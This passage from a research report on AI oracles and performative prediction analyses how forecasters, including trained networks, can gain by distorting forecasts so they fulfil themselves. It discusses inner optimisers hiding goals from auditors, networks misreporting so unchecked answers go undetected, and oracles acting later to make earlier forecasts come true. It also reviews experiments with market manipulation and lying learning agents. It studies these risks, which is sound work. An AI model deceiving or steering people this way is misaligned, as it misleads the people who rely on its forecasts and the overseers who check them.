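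The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements about each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. For example, Q could make all 10,000 errors because it misunderstood how gradual influence harms people.

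The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Experiments could refute either claim, for instance by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm either one.

The theorem also leaves out a good deal:

- harm from honest mistakes, or from people who misuse honest answers;
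- a prior or dataset that somebody has engineered to steer the answers;
- hostile inputs, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor;
- several predictors that influence one another, like the two companies' oracles forecasting semiconductor prices.

Even the exact posterior is only assumed to be safe. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

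### A goal-directed system inside the predictor

A network trained only to predict might still develop an *inner optimiser*, a part that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the goal would either show up in the explanations Q must give, where auditors could find it, or require a coordinated pattern of errors in Q's safety forecasts. Such errors raise J, and the theorem treats the pattern as rare.

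This reply again depends on C and R being small, in the case where that is least likely. A single goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors without coincidence. If the ability to plan also makes a network better at prediction, training may favour networks that plan, and C could be large even though nobody rewarded the goal. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as the size of its gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. They also concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer would miss.

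Scoring-rule theory identifies the best report for an expert who maximises her score. The safety argument depends on how often training produces a particular kind of network, which the theory doesn't estimate and the paper doesn't test experimentally. Bengio and colleagues list the properties that the labelling process and J must have, but they haven't built the labelling process or trained a predictor. Their design doesn't start from an existing language model, though they suggest fine-tuning one with their objective as a useful test.

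### Code that picks the forecast

For a self-fulfilling question, the developers ask Q what would happen if the system published a given forecast. Each of these conditional questions has one answer under the posterior. Surrounding code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast q that Q would still give if q were published.

Three forecasts of a bank run, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, would be accurate once the newspaper published them. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among such forecasts, but only by explicit criteria that people can audit. It could choose the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which here is 0.1. An expert who maximised the Brier score would instead have announced that a run was certain.

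If no forecast is correct, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error, but this can lead to a bad outcome. In the epidemic where the government acts only on forecasts above 0.5, the forecast with the smallest error is 0.5, which is off by 0.5. The government then does nothing and many people fall ill. The guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, because the same would have happened if the system had published nothing.

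The developers therefore still have to define harm, even though oracles appealed to researchers partly because nobody would have to write down what people value. Bengio and colleagues admit that writing a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser might amount to solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They think an imperfect definition is enough because it affects only the guardrail, not the training.

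### A set instead of a number

Heitzig wants a rule for this step that involves no preferences. In his start-up example, three forecasts (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9) are self-fulfilling, and an oracle that picked one of them would settle the founder's prospects on grounds that weren't in her question. He regards that choice as an act, so his oracle reports a set instead of a single forecast.

It is not enough to require that the probability after announcing a set lies somewhere in that set. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, so somebody would still have to choose between them. "Anywhere from 0 to 1" always passes. Readers may also narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. Heitzig therefore requires *strong self-consistency*:

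C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event if readers adopt the set C′ as their answer. If they adopt any subset of C, the resulting probability is in C, and every number in C results from some subset. The empty set is one of these subsets and means that readers adopt no answer, so C always contains the baseline probability.

Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the equation. Enlarging C can only add to F(C), because it gives readers more parts to adopt. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every operation of this kind on the subsets of [0, 1] leaves some set unchanged, and one such set is contained in all the others. Heitzig's oracle reports this smallest set. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, Knaster–Tarski applies even when the reaction function has jumps, and it identifies a single answer.

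### The crowdfunding campaign

For the crowdfunding campaign, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the baseline is 0.5. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, builds the set. The first step gives {0.5} and the second {0.5, 0.55}. If backers react to the midpoint of the range they are given, the third gives {0.5, 0.55, 0.5625, 0.575}. The largest number approaches 0.6 without reaching it, so Heitzig has to add such limits to the set.

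This set contains nothing between 0.5 and 0.55, because any forecast of at least 0.5 makes the true probability at least 0.55. Heitzig gets the whole range from 0.5 to 0.6 by allowing only intervals as answers. The formula 0.3 + 0.5p meets his two conditions on how people react to single forecasts.

The formula covers only single numbers, so it can't establish his third condition, that the reaction to a range stays within the reactions to the numbers in it. If backers react to the midpoint, the condition holds, and announcing "between 0.5 and 0.6" makes the true probability 0.575. If a vague answer discouraged backers and the probability fell to 0.45, the range would have to extend at least that far down. So the answer of 0.5 to 0.6 is correct only with an added assumption about how people respond to ranges. Filling the gap also gives up part of strong self-consistency, since no forecast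 in the range would make the true probability 0.52.

### What a range costs

A rule that leaves the oracle no choice of answer can still harm the person who asked. The table shows what happens to the start-up under several possible answers, assuming the founder and her investors react to the midpoint of a range.

| Published answer | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 0.4, the counterfactual oracle's forecast | 0.31 |
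| 0.1 to 0.4, Heitzig's smallest interval | 0.18 |
| 0.1 to 0.9, his wider variant | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

Reporting the smallest interval more than halves the founder's chances compared with giving no forecast. The interval also depends heavily on the baseline. At a baseline of 0.79 it would run from 0.1 to 0.79, but at 0.81 it would run from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig's wider variant removes this dependence here by including every forecast that would come true, but an investor learns little from "between 0.1 and 0.9". The designers must choose between the two versions in advance.

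Without the restriction to intervals, the answer can be hard to read. In Heitzig's simulation of a founder who is unsettled by vague answers, the smallest set contained every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40.

A wide range may be more useful to a guardrail than to an investor. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use the upper end of a range for the probability of harm to determine whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer the case elsewhere.

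### Scoring a set

Heitzig cites work from 2012 by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane on the difficulty of eliciting sets of probabilities with a proper scoring rule. An expert who believes only that a probability lies between 0.5 and 0.6 has a range of expected scores for each report. She can't choose the report with the highest expected score without a way to compare these ranges.

Heitzig avoids the problem by scoring a neural network's predictions instead of the set. The network predicts the single probability f(C) that would follow each possible answer C, and a separate search uses these predictions to find the smallest self-consistent set. After the oracle publishes that set, an ordinary proper rule scores the network's prediction for it against the outcome. Heitzig also requires that no learning signal pass back through the search's choice of answer.

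Without that condition, the search is a decision rule like those in decision markets, and the principal can check only the forecast for the answer it picks. If the network honestly reports correct forecasts for the crowdfunding campaign, the oracle publishes 0.5 to 0.6, the true probability of success is 0.575, and the expected Brier score is −0.244. If the network instead reports that the campaign would certainly succeed if the oracle published nothing, and is honest about everything else, the search returns 0.6 to 1. The true probability then becomes 0.7, and the expected score rises to −0.21.

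Nobody checks the false number, because the oracle always publishes something. Occasional erasures would test that number, but they would not test the network's predictions about ranges the oracle never published. His condition keeps training updates from giving the network the incentive, but it would not stop a network that already planned ahead to raise its score.

Nobody has yet tested this on a trained network. Heitzig's evidence consists of proofs and the simulated start-up, for which he wrote the reaction function himself. The proofs show that the search can finish. For the crowdfunding campaign, four corrections starting from the baseline come within 0.01 of the fixed point if the network's predictions are right.

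## Whether gradient descent produces a score-maximising expert

The dishonest experts in the elicitation theorems work out how each possible report would change the outcome, then choose the report with the highest expected score. Developers don't program a neural network to do this, but adjust its weights in small steps to improve its forecasts' scores. Whether this training rewards the network for influencing outcomes depends on how they calculate the adjustments.

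### Two slopes for the same score

Suppose a network forecasts a long series of similar crowdfunding campaigns, and the reaction function is again f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. After each campaign the developers record the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then ask how the Brier score −(p − y)² would have changed if the forecast had been slightly higher. With y held fixed, the answer is 2(y − p). Averaged over the campaigns that follow a forecast of p, this comes to

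2(f(p) − p) = 0.6 − p.

Training therefore raises forecasts below 0.6, lowers forecasts above it, and stops at 0.6, the only correct forecast.

The analyst who announced certain success allowed for the effect of her forecast on y. Her expected score, −0.3 + 0.1p, has a slope of 0.1 everywhere, so training that follows this slope pushes the forecast up to 1. The slope that treats y as fixed is lower by p − 0.5, which is the reward for influencing the backers.

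Oesterheld and colleagues show that ordinary supervised training follows the first slope even when it uses live outcomes. The training program stores each result as a 0 or a 1, with no formula connecting that number to the forecast, so its slope calculation leaves out the forecast's effect on the result. Developers who did have such a formula could leave out the effect with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating slopes.

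Reinforcement learning can follow the second slope without any formula. In a policy-gradient method, the system tries slightly different forecasts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more frequent. If the system alternates between 0.55 and 0.65, the campaigns succeed 57.5% and 62.5% of the time, and the average scores are −0.245 and −0.235. The forecasts drift upwards, although the system is never told that it affects the backers. The drift can be slow because single scores vary a lot. It would take roughly 900 campaigns at each forecast for the 0.01 gap to be twice its standard error. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the average score for each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate, also ends at 1.

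Developers can use reinforcement learning without rewarding influence if the system draws two forecasts independently, publishes one and is scored on the other. The scored forecast is then independent of the published one's effect, and the system settles at 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues cite decoupled approval as an existing method of this kind.

### Retraining on the results of the last forecast

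Developers often retrain in rounds instead of after every result. If the first model forecasts 1, 80% of the campaigns succeed, and a second model fitted to those results forecasts 0.8. After that 70% succeed, so the third model forecasts 0.7, and the next two forecast 0.65 and 0.625. Each round halves the forecast's distance from 0.6.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining of this kind converges to a single performatively stable model whenever

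ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, an upper limit on how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. For a single forecast under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepness of f, so the slope of f must stay strictly between −1 and 1.

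Retraining can fail when the slope is exactly −1. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p, because supporters of a likely winner stay at home. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a 20% success rate, so the retrained model forecasts 0.2, which leads to an 80% success rate, and the forecasts alternate forever. Small gradient steps would reach the correct forecast of 0.5, because each step moves only part of the way. Developers can also take many steps between releases. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, distinguish updating a model from deploying it, because only deployment shifts the data, and they prove rates of convergence for learning from samples.

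Those proofs assume that the loss curves upwards as a function of the model's parameters. That holds when the only parameter is the forecast itself, but not for the weights of a neural network, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network will behave like the crowdfunding example.

Training can also converge to a correct forecast that scores badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for sensitivities between γ/2β and γ/β, methods that find stable points converge to the model that performs worst once its own effect on outcomes is counted. The same happens with the reaction function f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which is correct but has an expected Brier score of −0.25. Every other forecast scores better, and forecasts of 0 and 1 both score −0.10.

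If there are several correct forecasts, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches, as it did in the market of small traders. In the bank run example, a first forecast of 0.59 leads down to 0.1 and one of 0.61 leads up to 0.9, so what happens to the bank depends on how the developers initialised the network.

In the epidemic example, no single forecast is correct, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 without end. Conditional forecasts can remove this loop. Boeken and colleagues show that if the truth of a conditional forecast doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces, retraining gives a correct model that stays the same from round to round. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" fits the results of every round, though the data must include some outbreaks with distancing and some without.

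### Two meanings of "no regret"

A learner's *regret* is the amount by which its total score falls short of a benchmark. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero over time. Such a learner can end at 0.6 or at 1, depending on the benchmark.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with an expert who sees each published forecast and so knows the true probability it produced, but not the result. The expert's own forecast is never published, and both are scored on the same campaigns. If the learner publishes 1, the expert forecasts 0.8 and scores −0.16 on average, while the learner scores −0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a strictly proper rule and a continuous f, under mild conditions on the scores, a learner has no regret if and only if its average prediction error shrinks to zero. The forecasts may keep moving between several fixed points, but if they settle,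 they settle on a fixed point.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses a different benchmark, the model that would have had the lowest loss if the learner had deployed it throughout. The loss is calculated on the outcomes that model would have caused. In the crowdfunding example the benchmark is the forecast of 1, so a learner that always publishes the correct forecast falls short of it by 0.04 on every campaign.

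| Published forecast | True probability | Expected score | Regret per campaign, same outcomes | Regret per campaign, own outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

The first kind of regret is the squared error of the forecast, the divergence that Boeken and colleagues wanted principals to penalise. Oesterheld and colleagues had to assume that their expert doesn't know the results, because an expert who knew them would score zero every time. Regret would then be the learner's score with the sign reversed, and minimising it would lead back to 1.

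Jagadeesan and colleagues' learner has to explore deliberately to reach the performative optimum. Suppose it publishes 0.6, observes that 60% of campaigns succeed, and knows that f has a slope of at most 0.5. If it published 0, the chance of success would be at least 0.3 and the score at most −0.3, so the learner can rule out this forecast without trying it. If it published 1, the chance of success could be as high as 0.8 and the score as high as −0.20. Since that would beat the current −0.24, the learner tries publishing 1 and finds that its score improves.

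Their algorithm's regret after T deployments is at most about

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. L measures how fast the loss changes with the data, and d measures how large a region of nearly optimal models the learner has to search. Both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average regret shrinks to zero. If the model has no effect on the data, ε is zero and the second term vanishes, because the results of a single deployment are then enough to evaluate every other model, apart from sampling error.

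### Old text, resolved questions and live forecasts

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next word of text that is already written. The model's predictions can't change the text, so the two slopes are identical and pretraining doesn't reward influence. But it doesn't directly reward accurate forecasts of events either. A model that continues a news story about a crowdfunding campaign is predicting what an analyst would write, and if analysts exaggerate because they benefit from it, the most accurate continuation is an exaggerated forecast.

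Some researchers train models on forecasting questions whose answers are already known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions from a prediction market. Chandak, Goel and colleagues, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated questions from news reports and kept later news away from the model. Both groups used reinforcement learning, which would push the crowdfunding forecast to 1 if the campaigns were live. It does not do so with resolved questions, because the model's answer cannot change the recorded result.

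Other forecasts can still have affected the outcomes of resolved questions. If backers saw a market price of 0.6 before they decided, 60% of the campaigns succeeded, and a model trained on those results learns to predict 0.6. If nobody published a forecast, half succeeded and the model learns to predict 0.5. Once the developers publish the model's forecasts and train new models on the results, each model still learns only from fixed outcomes, but successive models follow the retraining path towards 0.6.

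In live deployment, supervised updates on the results lead to a forecast of 0.6, while reinforcement learning on the scores leads to 1. Even supervised training can reward influence if the developers also choose between versions by their live scores. Suppose they release two versions, one that forecasts 0.6 and one that forecasts 0.7 because of some quirk of its training. The first scores −0.24 and the second −0.23, so they keep the second. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an automated search over training methods would do this systematically if it compared the methods by their accumulated scores. Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of feedback.

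### Readers who expect the forecast

Q-learning ends at 1 because backers react to the number the system publishes. Backers might instead guess the number beforehand, for example by asking an earlier copy of the same system. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), studies learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second box, which always holds $1,000.

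Their main theorem covers *value-based* reinforcement learning, in which the learner estimates each action's reward and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a learner can only converge to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose actions are all best given that the environment expects that policy. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because taking both boxes earns $1,000 more while the predictor expects one-boxing, and a learner that occasionally tries both will discover this. The learner can therefore converge only to taking both boxes and earning $1,000, although a policy of taking one box would earn $1 million. They also show that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some environments the learner cannot normally converge to one.

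Suppose the crowdfunding campaign's chance of success depends on the forecast that backers expect. If they expect 1, the chance is 0.8 whatever the system publishes, so 0.8 scores better than 1 and the learner moves away from 1. If the system forecasts in whole percentages, it can settle only at 0.6 or one percentage point to either side. When backers react to the published number instead, 1 is the best action whatever they expected, so it is ratifiable. The same learning algorithm therefore ends with an accurate forecast if readers react to the forecast they expect, and an exaggerated one if they react to the forecast they see.

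Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast p and tries to match q, while the other chooses q and tries to match f(p). If they choose at the same time, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the player choosing p goes first and knows how the other will respond, she chooses the performative optimum. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system might contain both players, with one part choosing the forecast and another holding the beliefs about the world that the forecast is meant to match.

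### Three networks with the same training score

Historical data cannot separate different kinds of oracle, as Hudson and Treutlein pointed out. If developers train only on past campaigns for which nobody published a forecast, the following networks would all answer 0.5 on the training data:

- one that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer;
- one that looks for an answer that will be correct once people have read it;
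- one that maximises its expected score.

When the developers start publishing forecasts, these networks output 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The elicitation theorems can't determine which network the developers have, so the dispute is about which kind gradient descent tends to find.

Hudson and Treutlein thought gradient descent might favour honest reporting, which takes less calculation than maximising a score. Their readers disagreed about whether it would also produce oracles that treat each question separately, a property called *myopia*. One said oracles would obviously be myopic by default. The reply was that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards it. Another reader warned that developers could lose this property by fine-tuning a model on human ratings. A third pointed out that a network trained to imitate people who plan ahead is unlikely to be myopic.

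In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces a maximiser. He describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, not as something the trained system must want. He doesn't rule out that a system could come to pursue reward, but he argues that this is not the default. On his account, there is little reason to expect a network trained on resolved questions to exaggerate its forecasts in order to sway readers, because its training never reinforced an exaggerated forecast for doing so.

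The same argument is less reassuring about live training. A network can learn to forecast 1 for crowdfunding campaigns because those forecasts scored well, without representing the score or the backers. It would then behave as the theorems predict on the kinds of question it was trained on. On an unfamiliar question, a score-maximising expert would work out a new way to make the event more predictable, while this network would only carry over its habit of exaggerating. This habit makes its forecasts inaccurate, but it is less dangerous than a general search for ways to influence people.

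Demski gave a more worried account in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a company building a machine that predicts everything. An intern points out that the machine's answers will shape events, and that it will somehow have to choose between answers that would each come true if it gave them. Even after the reassurance that the machine merely learns to reduce its errors, the characters go on to discuss what might develop inside it. One worry is that parts of the network compete for influence over its answers as traders do in a prediction market, where a trader can profit by making her own forecast come true.

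The examples in this report suggest when that worry applies. Suppose a network's forecast is a weighted average of two parts, and training gives more weight to whichever part was closer to the result. For the crowdfunding campaign, suppose one part always forecasts 0.9 and the other 0.6. With equal weights, the published forecast is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.675, so the part that forecasts 0.9 is further from the truth and loses weight. For the bank run, suppose one part forecasts 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the first has three-quarters of the weight, the published forecast is 0.7 and the chance of a run is about 0.72, so the first part gains weight and its forecast eventually comes true. With equal weights, the second part would have gained instead. A part can gain weight by making its own forecast come true, but in this model it needs a large initial share of the weight and does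 not plan anything. The market analogy becomes more serious if a part can affect events other than through the shared forecast.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), who include Hudson and Treutlein, proposed a safety strategy that depends on the more hopeful possibility, that the model remains a predictor and doesn't choose its answers for their effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of what its data would look like under given conditions, so users could get help by describing a situation and asking for the text that would follow. Hubinger and colleagues think fine-tuning with human ratings might only change which conditions the model predicts under, but that it might instead produce a system with goals of its own.

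Another difference appears only if a system can act after it has answered. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a network that aims for the highest expected accuracy when it makes a forecast from one that aims for the highest accuracy once the result is known. The two behave the same on old data, because the network has no chance to change those results after forecasting them. A question-answering system may never get such a chance. If developers later let the second network send messages or place orders, it would have a reason to do so to make its earlier forecasts come true, like the employee who forecast that her project would be late and then delayed it.

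## Experiments with traders, users and learning systems

The theorems identify reports that earn a forecaster more than honest ones would, but they don't show whether a real forecaster would find them. Researchers have looked for such reports among paid volunteers, in simulated markets and in small learning systems. A 2026 study examines the people being predicted, who may behave differently because they think somebody has predicted what they will do.

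### Traders paid to move the price

*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) tested the common worry that someone who wants a high price in a prediction market can get one by buying. In a laboratory market, the experimenters promised some traders an extra payment that depended on the median price. These traders bid higher, as expected, but did not make the price less accurate. One reason to expect this is that other traders can profit by selling to anyone who bids too much.

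The result doesn't always hold. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) cites a 2013 experiment by Deck and co-authors in which manipulators who had plenty of money, and whose only aim was to distort the price, succeeded and misled the people who relied on it. In the same year Gimpel and Teschner presented a laboratory experiment on markets that guide a decision. Traders with a stake in the decision manipulated the prices, and the decisions got worse.

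In experiments by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers could base a policy on market prices. They made too little use of the prices when there were manipulators in the market, and they also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none.

### Traders with no stake in the decision

The traders in these experiments had an outside reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm's theorems concern a trader who cares only about her trading profit, and Teschner and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate that case.

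They hired 398 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person traded alone against an automated market maker in two markets, one for each of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and the trader knew the exact number. A program played the principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball. After trading closed, the program chose an urn, drew a ball from it, paid the trader according to the ball's colour, and cancelled all trades in the other urn's market. Each person played eight rounds.

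Suppose urn A has 68 black balls and a price of 0.68, while urn B has 32 black balls and a price of 0.60. If the trader corrects B's price to 0.32 and leaves A's price unchanged, the program draws from A and she earns nothing. If she also pushes A's price below 0.32, the program draws from B and pays her for the correction.

Such a lie was profitable in about half of the 3,092 rounds that Teschner and colleagues analysed, and on average it earned five times as much as honesty. The researchers made it easy to find by displaying the expected payout in each market and excluding the nearly half of applicants who made any mistake in a test of the rules. The table shows how often the traders left the worse urn with the higher price, and how often the program then drew from the worse urn.

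| How the program chose an urn | Traders | Worse urn had the higher price | Program drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders manipulated prices when the prices affected the choice. In rounds where lying was profitable, the errors in the two prices added up to about 6 cents more than when the program drew from both urns. In the other rounds there was no such difference. But even when nobody had a reason to lie and every trader knew the right prices, the errors added up to about 33 cents. Confusion or carelessness therefore distorted the prices far more than manipulation did. The stakes were low, with an average payment of $2.49 for about 15 minutes.

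Teschner and colleagues conclude that a random element in the decision does not deter manipulation and leads to worse choices. Their finding on manipulation is not evidence against the remedy of Chen and colleagues, which requires the principal to divide each score by the chance of the action taken. Teschner and colleagues describe cancelled trades but no such division. Without it, the expert who advised on two advertising campaigns still gained by lying when the firm drew lots, so theory predicts roughly what they found. How much randomising worsens the choices depends on how often the principal goes against the prices. The figures in the table imply that this program took the urn with the higher price only about two times in three, and a principal could randomise and still follow the prices much more often.

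In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs under a time limit, and the program either tossed a coin or always chose the option with the higher price. Teschner and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the two rules and conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. A second trader does make the lie riskier, because she can profit by pushing A's price back up.

The data are too limited to support so strong a conclusion. In rounds where lying was profitable, following the prices changed the combined error by −0.6 cents with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −10 to +9 cents. That range includes the effect from the first experiment. Both traders also knew what was in the urns, so either could recognise a lie. Firms open markets because different people know different things, which makes a false price harder to spot.

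### How much money a manipulator needs

Much of the evidence that prediction markets resist manipulation comes from sites that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, while some newer sites accept positions in the millions. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates an election market in which one trader is far richer than the rest. The 100 ordinary traders receive noisy news about the race and update their beliefs. The rich trader, or whale, always values the contract 10 cents too high and never learns.

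Across 100 simulations at each level of wealth, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market, or about 67 times the budget of an average trader, to distort the price meaningfully. Ordinary traders with good information made money from the distortion.

The 40% is a matter of judgement, not a threshold. Smart and colleagues also derive a formula for the point at which the price settles:

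price error = the whale's share of the money × the whale's own error.

A whale with 40% of the money and an error of 10 cents moves the price by 4 cents, and one with 20% moves it by 2 cents. A whale who wanted to mislead people would trade as if her error were much larger. If the formula held in a decision market, a whale with just over a third of the money in campaign B's market could lift B's price from 0.25 past campaign A's 0.50 by trading as if B were certain to succeed. If the two prices were only 2 cents apart, a whale could mislead the firm with much less money.

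The simulation doesn't model that situation, since the outcome doesn't depend on the price. The whale is stubborn but doesn't trade strategically, so it never waits until the last minute to trade. The whale's influence also depends on the other traders. When they gave some weight to the market price in forming their beliefs, the price recovered from a shock about as fast as before. When they relied on it completely, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

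### Simulated traders that learn by trial and error

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, had agents learn from their payments, whereas Smart and colleagues gave their traders fixed rules. In each round the principal picks one of two urns and hopes to get a good one, in which two-thirds of the balls are red, rather than a bad one, in which one-third are. Each agent sees one ball from a random urn, reads the current forecasts for both urns and revises them. The principal pays the agent according to the change in the logarithmic score, and policy-gradient training adjusts the weights that turn what the agent has seen into a report.

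Wang and Pfeiffer first applied Chen and colleagues' remedy in full. The principal chose the urn with the better forecast nine times in ten and divided each score by the probability of choosing that urn. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to produce nearly correct final forecasts, as accurate as those of a single agent that saw every ball. The single agent needed more training when it had more balls to interpret, but the groups did not. The principal still picked a good urn less often than a principal with perfect forecasts would, because one time in ten it chose the urn that looked worse.

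When the principal always chose the favourite, a lone agent could gain by lying. In most runs it still learned to report honestly, and so earned less than it could have. In the other runs it learned to understate the chances of one urn after seeing a red ball from the other.

This lie is easier to learn after a red ball. Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2, and the agent draws a red ball from urn 1, which raises its chance of being good to 0.67. An honest agent earns nothing, since the principal still takes urn 2. If the agent reports 0.67 for urn 1 but lowers the forecast for urn 2 to just under 0.67, the principal takes urn 1 and the agent expects to gain 0.057. If the agent lowers the forecast for urn 2 only to 0.68, the principal still takes urn 2, and the agent's expected loss is only about 0.001.

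After a blue ball, the chance for urn 1 drops to 0.33. The agent could still earn 0.057 by getting urn 1 chosen, but it would have to lower its report for urn 2 below 0.33, and lowering it only to 0.4 would lose 0.18. Training that changes reports in small steps has to pass through these losing reports to reach the profitable one. Wang and Pfeiffer never saw an agent learn to lie after a blue ball.

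This supports the view that gradient training does not automatically produce the score-maximising expert described in the theorems. The support is limited because these agents have only a dozen weights and cannot plan. An agent that could calculate the gain from a large cut would not need to find it in small steps.

With three agents and a principal that always chooses the urn with the highest forecast, the first agent learned to overstate the chances of both urns. The next two corrected it, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the randomised rule. The first agent ended up with most of the money, whereas the three earned similar amounts under the randomised rule. Hudson found the same incentive to overstate among rival experts with different information. In this experiment, the principal's choice of an urn is evidence that the later agents' balls favoured it.

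*Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023) used the same learning system to test the proposal that traders forecast a proxy, such as a survey result, instead of the outcome. The agents again learned to perform as well as a calculation that used all their information, and the principal never had to choose an urn it thought was worse.

### People who believe an AI has predicted them

In all these experiments the forecasts could change the principal's choice but not the contents of the urns. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied people's own decisions, which do respond to forecasts. They had people play Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the player will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The prediction is final before she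 chooses, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking only box B.

There was no real predictor behind the game. Naito and Shirado fixed the predictions in advance and told the players nothing about how accurate the system was. They ran four studies online with 1,305 people in total:

- In the first study (200 people), 41% took only box B when they believed that an AI had predicted them, against 26% when a random wheel had filled the box.
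- In the second (601 people), the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. A chat with a language model beforehand made no significant difference.
- In the third (303 people), the players read stories about a job interview, a phone plan and freelance work. They gave up the sure gain in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted them, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

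These figures show that announcing a forecaster can change behaviour even if nobody sees the forecast. Human experts had a somewhat stronger effect than AI, so the effect is not specific to AI. The third study is weaker evidence than the first two because it used hypothetical choices.

In the fourth study, 201 people completed five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted that one group would take only box B and that the other would take both. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would think that the AI had improved.

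The rise came from the group for which the AI always predicted both boxes, where the share who took only box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning may explain much of it. Box B was always empty for these players, so taking it alone earned them nothing. The extra dollar from taking both boxes cannot be the whole explanation, because the other group could also earn it ($4 instead of $3) and the share who took only box B there stayed level. Players may learn more readily from earning nothing than from missing out on a dollar. The players' estimates of the AI's accuracy barely moved and averaged 57.6%.

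These players had to choose before they saw the prediction, so they responded to what they expected it to be, whereas readers in the bank run example respond to a number they have seen. Once people have learned what to expect, a predictor that never changes its answer can become more accurate.

In the last round, the predictor that always predicted both boxes was right about 69% of the time, and the other about half the time. If a developer had released both and kept the more accurate one, future players would be choosing between $0 and $1 instead of between $3 and $4, even though no part of the predictor was designed to produce that result.

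### When training selects for influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection of this kind makes learning systems exploit their influence on the data they will meet later. A news recommender, for example, might drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the system learns as if it didn't. The experiments looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

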